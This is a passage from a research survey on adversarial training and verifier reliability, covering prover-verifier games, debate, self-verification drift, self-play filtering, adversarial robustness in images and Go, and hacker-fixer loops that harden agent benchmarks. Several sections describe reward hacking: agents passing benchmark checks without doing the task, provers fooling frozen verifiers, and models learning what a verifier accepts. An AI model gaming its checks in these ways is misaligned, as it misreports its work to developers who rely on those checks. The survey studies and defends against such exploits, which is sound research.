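Anil and colleagues had earlier tested the game on two tasks small enough for a thorough attack: their toy problem with the ambiguous message, and the search for a blue plus sign in a picture of 10 by 10 cells. After training, they froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover further and by adjusting the prover's messages directly to raise the verifier's score.

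The frozen verifier still accepted every true claim. It rejected every false one except under direct message attacks on the picture task, where it scored 0.99. A verifier trained with a prover that always helped accepted every true claim but rejected no false ones. A verifier trained only with an honest prover can treat the message as the answer and never learn to check it. The tables label the score for rejecting false claims "precision", but precision cannot be zero if true claims are accepted. The captions also use "specificity", the share of false claims rejected, which fits the numbers.

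The decoupled game in Kim and Lee was meant to remove the cost in accuracy. They trained a solver and a translator from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Translator in the decoupled game | 56.9% |
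| Prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator's accuracy is mostly a result of the design, since it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The evidence that its solutions are easier to check is limited. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee report only two rounds and no human test. They also warn that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

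### Training debaters and critics

Early results from training debaters were encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that language-model judges answered questions about long passages of text more accurately after reading debates between models trained to win them. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not improve accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Radhakrishnan in which supervised training made debaters more convincing and judges more accurate. They point out that such work relies mainly on questions about stories, with verified quotations as evidence. The debaters' advantage in that setting is access to the text, whereas debate as a safety method is meant for models that reason better than the judge.

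A simpler adversarial game has since worked with a more reliable judge. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator against a critic that names one likely fault in each output, such as a false statement in a biography or a test case that a program will fail. An external validator checks only that fault. If the fault is real, the critic earns the reward, and otherwise the generator does. This resembles both a one-step debate and CEGIS with a learned search for counterexamples. The validator prevents the critic from winning with an invented fault. However, a faulty output still passes if the critic misses the fault, so the false-accept rate depends on how well the critic searches.

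Training Qwen3-8B with a reward model that was updated alongside it raised the share of correct facts in its eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 76,800 validator calls. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 438,949 calls, and training with a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. The experiment used the same validator to train the models and to measure the results, so the scores would not reveal whether a generator had learned to exploit the validator's errors.

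### A test of prover-estimator debate

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested the protocol in which a prover splits its claim into subclaims and an estimator gives their probabilities. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both began as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Two larger language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the judge at the final step, using a majority vote over repeated checks.

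The estimator trained in every iteration to match the judge's verdicts on subclaims, while the prover trained by reinforcement learning in every fifth. This schedule follows the theorists' advice to update the estimator more often than the prover, but there were at most 100 iterations, so the prover trained no more than 20 times.

The prover failed to learn rather than converging to a bad equilibrium, although the paper's abstract describes the agents as converging to degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator or made the debate uninformative. In the training records, the prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models also showed no clear improvement. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little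 to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave all of them probabilities near 50%.

Twenty updates are too few to separate these outcomes. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Helff and colleagues, exploitation appeared only after about 250 steps. Larger models might not have helped much without longer training, and the 8-billion-parameter run already took four days for 120 iterations.

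The experiment also changes the part of the protocol that protects against obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou's estimator gives each subclaim its own probability instead of rating every combination, so it cannot represent the belief that exactly one of ten subclaims is false. Treating ten estimates of 90% as independent implies a 35% chance that all ten subclaims are true.

The theorem assumes an estimator close to a best response, stable arguments and a judge whose verdicts define the truth. Guan and Hou report that all three assumptions failed and the judge's noisy verdicts were only weakly related to correctness. Humans had verified the answers to the questions but not the subclaims, so nobody can tell how much of the estimator's error was really the judge's. Repeated votes by the same model do not settle this.

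Because these assumptions failed, the result is evidence against the hope that a developer can set up the rewards and leave ordinary training to produce the rest, but not against the theorem. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, though the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and no test for obfuscation. They recommend starting with subclaims that a program can check, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training both players together.

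### One model in both roles

Many recent systems use the same weights for the learner and the verifier. This saves memory, and the verifier always trains on the learner's current output. But a single update can change both the answers and the standard for judging them.

Trusted labels do not fully prevent this. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs, using test results as labels for both tasks. They describe two ways the training can collapse.

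In the first, the verifier gives every program a score near 0.5. Suppose its reward is one minus the distance between its score and the truth (1 for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one). If it can't tell whether a program works, every score gets a reward of 0.5 on average, so training doesn't push its scores away from 0.5. Singh and colleagues give the reward only when the score is within 0.2 of the truth. A score of 0.5 then gets no reward, while a score of 0 or 1 still gets 0.5 on average.

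The second collapse involves both roles, because a model that writes empty programs can earn a high reward for verification by easily recognising them as wrong. The remedy was to train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. With both safeguards, joint training raised first-attempt success on three programming benchmarks by 2.7 to 8.7 points over training only the generator. Training the verifier on programs collected beforehand worked less well than training it on the model's current ones.

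### Verifiers that accept everything or reject everything

Without trusted labels, the verifier can drift. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. The model checked its own answers against a list of requirements, and its reward depended on how many it judged satisfied. An update could raise this reward by improving the answers or by making the model judge them more leniently. Over 400 steps, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% on an instruction-following test that a program can mark exactly. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to the verifier approving nearly everything.

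Their remedy combines several measures. The model also trains as a verifier on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers, which it labels by repeated voting. A penalty discourages "yes" votes on answers that have failed at least one requirement. After 100 steps, the versions scored as follows:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 74.8% |
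| Labelled examples, 3 votes, weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Recent answers added | 76.3% |
| 8 votes instead of 3 | 77.0% |

These runs were much shorter than the one that collapsed, so they do not show whether the remedy prevents the drift or only delays it. The system also uses labelled examples, so it no longer depends only on its own judgement. Separate, fixed verifiers with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters raised the score to 84.2% and 85.0% respectively in 500 steps, but the longer training makes the comparison uneven.

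The form of the question also affects a verifier's reliability. When the 20-billion-parameter verifier judged whole answers, it accepted 47.7% of the correct ones and rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones, so J was only 0.14. When it judged one requirement at a time, the figures were 87.3% and 71.7%, and J was 0.59. The disadvantage is that a wrong answer now earns a partial reward if it meets most of its requirements.

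Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, describe drift in the opposite direction. They study mathematics training in which the model's most common answer to a problem is used as the correct label. This can work surprisingly well at first, because even a wrong label often gives the right reward. Suppose a model answers a problem 64 times, and 20 answers give the same wrong number, 10 are correct and 34 are wrong in various other ways. The 34 rightly receive no reward, so 53% of the rewards are right. But training makes the answers more alike. If 60 of them later give the same wrong number, one is correct and three are wrong in other ways, only 5% of the rewards are right. In Pan and colleagues' experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct rewards over all problems fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70%.

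A trained verifier could help by filtering out problems whose most common answer looks wrong. When Pan and colleagues combined an existing method for this with the majority labels, the verifier came to reject nearly every solution, right or wrong. The model then revised answers that didn't need it, and its final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero.

Their own method gives the verifier equal numbers of solutions that reach the most common answer and solutions that reach a rare one, which removes the reward for always giving the same verdict. If 80% of the training examples are labeled "wrong", a verifier that always outputs "wrong" is right 80% of the time, but with equal numbers it is right only half the time. The stable version also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison does not prove that balance alone prevented the collapse.

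With these changes, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%. The verifier's rejection rate for wrong solutions rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, so about half still passed. It rejected about 5% of correct solutions throughout, and J therefore rose from about 0.17 to 0.45. Averaged over four benchmarks, final accuracy was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with majority labels alone, depending on the model. Majority voting works as a starting point only if the model is right often enough that its common answers are more likely to be correct than its rare ones, and the loop has no independent check to detect where that fails.

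The direction of the drift seems to depend on the reward. Dash and colleagues' model was rewarded for every "yes" its own answers received. Pan and colleagues' verifier was rewarded for matching labels, and outputting "wrong" was the easier way to match them.

### Filtering the tasks in self-play

In self-play, the model also writes the problems, so its errors can affect what it trains on next. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of these problems from the quality of the reward. The same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model acts as proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails.

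The experiment varies three things. The filter admits either only programs that run and give the same output twice, or everything in the right format. The solver's reward depends on either the program's true output or agreement among 16 of the solver's own answers. The proposer's reward measures the solver's failures against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight combinations, then repeated them in a toy language in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number output.

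| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python accuracy | Toy-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Its own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
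| Off | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the toy language. With the filter on, the model learned Python even when neither reward used the true output, but every Python run collapsed when the filter was off.

The collapses had two causes. An agreement reward is highest when all 16 answers are the same, whether they are right or wrong, and without the filter the solver reached almost complete agreement and almost zero accuracy within about 200 steps. When the reward was based on the true output, the proposer began to write programs whose output varied from run to run, for example because Python does not always print the elements of a set in the same order. Such a program has no single correct output for the solver to predict.

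Results in the toy language, which cannot express such programs, support this explanation. Solvers trained there on true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without the filter. With 150 test questions, chance moves a score by about four points, so 0.50 and 0.58 are hard to tell from 0.53. Training can therefore avoid collapse without the filter if the language itself rules out ambiguous problems.

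Pu and colleagues also found that, in Python, the agreement-trained solver collapsed sooner when the proposer had access to true outputs. They suggest that this proposer's clean, well-structured programs made it easier for the solver's answers to agree. In the toy language, however, the proposer that relied on its own claims led to lower final accuracy, so the effect may not be general.

They then let a fixed share of the rejected programs through. Neither reward used true outputs. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was 0.651 at a leak rate of 20% and fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average over several kinds of problem did not show this collapse. It was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its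 starting value of 0.313, and fell below that value only at 70%.

A developer who watched only the broad average would have missed a complete failure on the task being trained. The gap on the training problems gave an earlier warning, but measuring it requires the true outputs, which an agreement reward is supposed to make unnecessary.

Pu and colleagues compare the leak rates with the J threshold. The filter accepts every valid program and a share ε of the invalid ones, so its J is 1 − ε, which is still 0.6 when accuracy collapses. They conclude that self-play needs a J well above zero. But the threshold was derived for a checker that scores answers to a fixed set of problems, while this filter selects the problems and a different signal scores the answers. The result shows that a filter with a high J can be inadequate, but it does not contradict the earlier theorem.

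Another run kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Its accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence that loosening the filter is harmful even after the model has stabilised. But the run with a 5% leak from the start scored 0.668, so the drop may partly reflect variation between runs.

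The strict filter prevented collapse, but progress still stalled. Progress was fast for about the first 160 steps, while the proposer still supplied new problems, then slowed while the solver reused old ones. It stopped after about step 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were entering the training pool.

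## Adversarial training and repair over many rounds

Pu and colleagues' self-play stalled when the proposer ran out of new problems. In adversarial training, the attack searches for altered images that fool the latest version of the classifier, so new problems keep coming for as long as it can find them. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write the training problem as

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

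Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, xᵢ for an image with the correct label yᵢ, and δ for a change to the image from the permitted set Δ. The loss ℓ is high when the classifier f_θ is wrong. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most ε = 8/255 of its full range.

The outer minimum is ordinary training, and the inner maximum is the verifier's search for the worst alteration to an image. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) notes that finding this alteration exactly is NP-hard, so developers use an approximate search, called an attack. If the attack finds no alteration that fools the classifier, the classifier counts as robust on that image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right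 under attack. A false accept is an image that counts as robust only because the attack missed a permitted alteration that would fool the classifier. A weak attack therefore makes robust accuracy look too high.

The fastest search takes a single step. It calculates the slope of the loss once and moves each of the image's 3,072 colour values by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. A multi-step attack takes smaller steps and recalculates the slope after each one, which is slower but more accurate.

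### How a classifier fools a single-step attack

Wong and colleagues trained small classifiers with both kinds of attack, then tested them with a strong multi-step attack of 50 steps and ten random restarts:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strong attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
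| Single step of 10/255 from a random starting point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Single step of 16/255 from a random starting point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

They named the failure in the first and third rows catastrophic overfitting. It happens suddenly. In a run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to zero around epoch 23 (the 23rd pass through the training images). At the same time, accuracy under the single-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so robustness would have seemed to double to anyone measuring only that attack.

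The single-step attack is exact if the slope of the loss is constant across the permitted range, but it can fail badly if the slope changes. Suppose an alteration of size δ, between 0 and 1, changes the loss by 4δ(1 − δ). The slope at the original image is positive, so the attack takes the full step to δ = 1, where the loss is back at its original value. The loss is 1 higher at δ = 0.5, which an attack that moves 0.25 at a time reaches in two steps. Training on the single-step result doesn't penalize the classifier for this weakness in the middle of the range.

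Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random starting point helps mainly because it makes the average alteration smaller. It raised the largest ε at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy still fell to zero at 10/255. Shortening the step worked about as well. They prevented the collapse, even for large alterations, by adding a penalty that keeps slopes at neighbouring points aligned.

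Researchers still disagree about what drives the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a classifier every 100 batches during single-step training. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from a robust running average of earlier weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, but robust accuracy fell by about 70%. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust ones.

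Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. The attack calculates its alteration from the correct label, so a classifier can learn to infer the label from the alteration. This would explain why accuracy under the training attack can rise so high. Pan attributes the drift largely to random noise, but also finds that it has a persistent direction in plain single-step training, which fits Zhao and colleagues' account better.

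Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack drops on held-out images. It prevented collapse in every run with a base method that otherwise collapsed half the time on CIFAR-10, but it fails with plain single-step training. The reset works because a better verifier, run once per epoch, checks the one inside the loop.

That outer verifier also has to be strong enough to detect failures. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack rose to 86%, while the ten-step attack broke the classifier.

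The slopes can also become useless without any gain in robustness. Suppose a two-class classifier scores an image's correct class 2 points higher than the other, and someone multiplies all its scores by 100. Its predictions stay the same for both altered and unaltered images, so it is as easy to fool as before. But the slope of the usual logarithmic loss with respect to the margin between the two scores falls from about 0.12 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. An attack that follows this slope has no direction to move in, so the image counts as robust.

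### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

To catch such cases, RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, one of which needs no slopes. Its entry for the standard multi-step method, published in 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10. The best entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reaches 73.71%, using a much larger network and 300 million additional synthetic images. The leaderboard has no entries from 2025 or 2026, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that model first.

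*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher record, 75.28%, for a version of the same network with an extra processing component. An attack adapted to that component reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the network without it. An adapted attack also reduced the accuracy of another classifier with the same component from an apparent 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without the component. In both cases, the component seems to have weakened the test instead of strengthening the classifier. Four published defences near the bottom of the leaderboard have a robust accuracy below 2%.

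Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in Bunzel's comparison average 93.65% on such images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

Classifiers also shouldn't aim for 100% accuracy on attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that people get only about 90% of them right, because in roughly 10% the original label no longer fits. Those images are false counterexamples, and a classifier trained to give them their original labels learns the wrong answers. The paper estimates from its scaling laws that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs current at the time.

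### Certified training

Certified training replaces the attack with a bound on the worst case, as in the method of Dvijotham and colleagues. The simplest approach, the interval method, calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst combination of these values, no permitted alteration can change the answer. The checker therefore never falsely accepts, apart from rounding errors, but it can falsely reject. Suppose two units both equal x, where x is between −1 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but the interval method treats the units as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2.

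Training on this bound favours networks whose intervals are narrow, which limits what they can represent. RobustBench lists one certified CIFAR-10 classifier, a five-layer network from 2020. It is provably robust on 32.24% of test images and classifies 32.64% correctly under the strongest known attack, so the bound certifies almost every image that withstands the attack. But it gets only 44.73% of unaltered images right, which is about the accuracy that the 2018 classifier trained with multi-step attacks has while under attack.

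For a fixed network, a tighter bound certifies at least as many images. In training, however, tighter bounds have often produced worse networks than plain intervals, partly because gradient descent needs a bound that changes smoothly with the weights. Interval bounds have no sudden jumps, but some tighter bounds do. For example, one tighter method handles a common unit, which outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, by enclosing the output between two straight lines. This lets the method track how units depend on each other. The lower line is either zero or the input itself, whichever leaves less space between the two lines. If the input ranges from −1 to 0.99, the lower line is zero, but if it ranges from −1 to 1.01, the lower line is the input, whose minimum is −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the unit's lower bound from 0 to −1, and the gradient on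 either side does not reflect the jump.

Exact verification avoids the looseness but is feasible only for small networks. Wong and colleagues verified a digit classifier trained with single-step attacks. At ε = 0.1, the classifier was correct on 97.53% of images under the strong attack, but exact verification found only 96.8% robust. If both figures cover the same images, the attack missed about 0.7 of the 3.2 percentage points that were not robust, a false-accept rate of over a fifth. At ε = 0.3, exact verification took too long to complete.

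### Alternating best responses and convergence

Adversarial training isn't guaranteed to converge, even with a perfect attack. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier with two labels. In each round, the attacker finds the alteration to the data that most harms the current classifier, and the learner then trains to the optimum on the altered data.

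Suppose a feature averages 0.01 for one label and −0.01 for the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02. If the learner gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.01 and 0.01. The signs are now reversed, so the learner gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original averages in the other direction, to 0.03 and −0.03, and the weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that when there are many such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the weights never converge.

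The game has an equilibrium in which the attacker shifts the feature's averages to zero and no further. The feature is then uninformative, so the learner gives it no weight. This equilibrium classifier is unique and robust. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is weaker than the worst-case attack, which alternating training always uses.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one robust feature, which matches the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak ones like the feature in the example. Alternating training classified 100% of the unaltered examples correctly but none under attack. They then put the formula for the worst alteration directly into the learner's loss, so that training accounted for how the attack would respond. This makes the learner the leader in a leader-follower game, and its accuracy was 70% both with and without the attack.

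In practice, developers usually take one small step after each attack instead of training to the optimum. If the attack is accurate, that step generally lowers the min-max loss itself. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the two methods were about equally robust with one step per round. Alternating training lost about 10 points of robust accuracy with two steps and almost 20 with three. Much of the problem therefore comes from training too thoroughly against an outdated attack.

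Theoretical guarantees are weaker for neural networks. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both players may choose at random, but a developer can know that one exists without knowing how to reach it. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) notes that the game-theoretic analyses cover toy models and that the training of practical networks is hard to analyse.

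Convergence proofs for extremely wide, overparametrised networks, which have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, show that gradient descent can bring the loss on attacked training images close to the lowest value available near the starting weights. The loss in these proofs depends on the attack used in training, so if that attack is weak, a low loss may be a false accept. The proofs also don't establish robustness on new images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines gradually as training continues.

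### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

In 2023, researchers found that a weak but specially trained opponent could beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. This happened even though Go seems a better setting for robustness than image classification, since the best programs are far stronger than people, the rules limit the attacker to legal moves, and the winner is always clear. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to remove the weakness with nine rounds of attack and retraining in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

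In each round, the defender trained until its win rate stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the new defender until it won most games or used up its computing budget.

Each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on, and it generally beat all the earlier attackers too. Its training data still included games from every round, which served as a store of counterexamples, so the loop did not cycle. But the final defender was still vulnerable to new attackers:

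| Attacker | Positions the defender examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

The ninth attacker used 26% as much computation as the final defender, and the separate attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5%. Retraining did help. The separate attacker won much less often when the defender searched more deeply, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the original program at high search depths.

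The attackers in the nine rounds all used variants of the same strategy. People see the variants as nearly identical and can easily learn to counter them, but the defender had to learn to counter each one almost separately. Each round seems to have eliminated few wrong candidates, whereas a good counterexample in CEGIS eliminates many at once.

A failed attack can also be misleading. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively poorly against their own defenders, which made those defenders look robust. The ninth attacker beat all three defenders, even when the defenders searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. A loop that stopped at the first failed attack could have certified the fifth defender.

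KataGo also remained vulnerable after repeated adversarial training. Its developers began training it on positions from the known attack in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that used a qualitatively different strategy and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The developers added positions from that attack to the training data, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when it searched 65,536 positions per move. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer didn't remove the weakness either.

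Defending against a fixed attack took little computation, but finding attacks took 18 times as much as training the defenders over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or using methods related to double oracle that keep a population of strategies.

### Repairing the checker with a hacker, a fixer and a solver

Other loops attack and repair the verifier itself. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 computer tasks that developers use to test and train AI agents. On 323 of them (16%), a language model could pass the automatic checks without doing the task. Their remedy, published in June 2026, gives language models three roles:

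1. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round and may read the verifier's code.
2. The fixer changes the verifier to reject the exploit that the hacker found.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the change. If it fails, the loop discards the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if all three of the hacker's attempts fail. Without a solver, the hacker and fixer could settle on a verifier that rejects everything, since it would have no false accepts.

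Gemini 3 Flash acted as hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired verifiers. In some attacks it received a description of a publicly known exploit. The loop did much better on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, than on Terminal Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks:

| Attempts that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
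|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using known exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

On Terminal Bench, the success rates of known exploits and honest attempts both fell by 11 points. By that measure, the verifiers became stricter without getting better at telling the two apart. But they did improve against attacks made without hints.

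The 98% for honest attempts on KernelBench depends on a correction made after the loop had finished. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution. The fixer blocked a standard way of submitting programs, which the reference solution did not use, so the final verifier rejected every honest attempt as well as every attack, and J was zero. The fixer largely corrected the problem in round 11, but in the next two rounds it copied the faulty code back from other tasks, just as a learner without a full store can return to an earlier error. Zhong and colleagues then gave the fixer the failed honest attempts and had it relax the rules, which restored the 98% without letting any of the test attacks through.

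Differences between the benchmarks help explain the gap. The KernelBench tasks in the experiment all use the same verifier, so the fixers could share their repairs. The final verifier for the task that Zhong and colleagues tested drew on work from 13 other tasks. Each Terminal Bench task has its own verifier, and these verifiers share only some of their code. In at least one Terminal Bench task, a proper solution and a shortcut leave the same observable result, so no change to the verifier can distinguish them.

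In the KernelBench test, the attacker also could not adapt to the repairs, because Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against each version of the verifier. The Go experiments suggest that fixed attacks are easier to defend against than adaptive ones.

The loop also stopped sooner when the hacker searched less hard. On KernelBench, when the hacker could not read the verifier's code and repairs were not shared, it found no new exploits after two rounds. This met the loop's criterion for a robust verifier, yet 52% of attacks using known exploits still succeeded. With code access and shared repairs, the hacker was still finding new exploits when the experiment ended after 14 rounds.

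### Separating the verifier from the agent

The October 2026 follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), suggests another reason for the poor result on Terminal Bench. Zeng and colleagues first moved the verifier to a separate workspace and copied over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, this alone reduced the success rate of known exploits by Claude Opus 5 from 95.4% to 18.3%, and the repair loop then reduced it to 5.2%. Without the separation, 82.0% of these attacks still succeeded after the loop. The tasks and attackers differ from those in June, but the comparison suggests that the earlier fixer was repairing checks that the agent could still interfere with.

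The new loop also tests each repair more thoroughly. A reviewer rejects changes that weaken the checks or alter the task, the repaired verifier must accept a collection of known honest solutions, and a solver must complete the task from scratch. One repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the solver's new attempt showed that it would have rejected a valid new one. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three tests, the success rate of honest attempts fell from 91.2% to 71.2%.

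GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model, did the repairs on Terminal Bench. The results against Opus 5 were:

| Stage | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks without hints | Successful attacks by a model that could read the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
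| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repeated repair worked better than a single large repair. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and gave them all to the fixer at once. With validation, the resulting verifiers still accepted 83.3% of attacks by a model that could read the verifiers. Without validation, they accepted 72.5%, but fewer honest attempts passed. The loop searches for attacks again after every change, so it can respond to weaknesses that remain or appear after a single repair.

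Progress had slowed by the end. Between rounds 5 and 15, the success rate of attacks without hints fell by only one point. The success rate of attacks by a model that could read the verifier was still falling by about one point per round, but nearly two-thirds of these attacks worked after the last round.

KernelBench looks less secure by this measure. After the repairs, none of Opus 5's attacks there succeeded when it couldn't read the verifier's code, but 81.1% succeeded when it could, so the zero success rate depends on keeping the code hidden. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model against the repaired verifiers. A model in training normally can't read the code, but it could gradually learn what the verifier accepts from the rewards it receives over many thousands of attempts.

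## Evidence from large training runs and working systems

Unlike Zeng and colleagues, companies that build large models train against their verifiers, for hundreds or thousands of updates, and some have published what went wrong. Their reports can show that models exploit verifiers at full scale and which fixes the developers adopted, but seldom why a fix worked. The developer is usually the only source for what happened during training.

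### A proof writer and a verifier that train in turn

Many mathematical proofs have no final answer to check against a key, and a wrong argument can still lead to a right answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs without such a key. The company collected 17,503 contest problems and built the loop in four steps.

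1. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).
2. A verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.
3. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned from expert ratings to judge whether the faults that the verifier listed were real.
4. A proof writer trained by reinforcement learning, with the verifier's score as its reward.

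The meta-verifier closes a gap in step 2, where a verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score but inventing the fault. DeepSeek therefore multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its criticisms. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement, so part of the rise could come from criticisms that the meta-verifier overrates.

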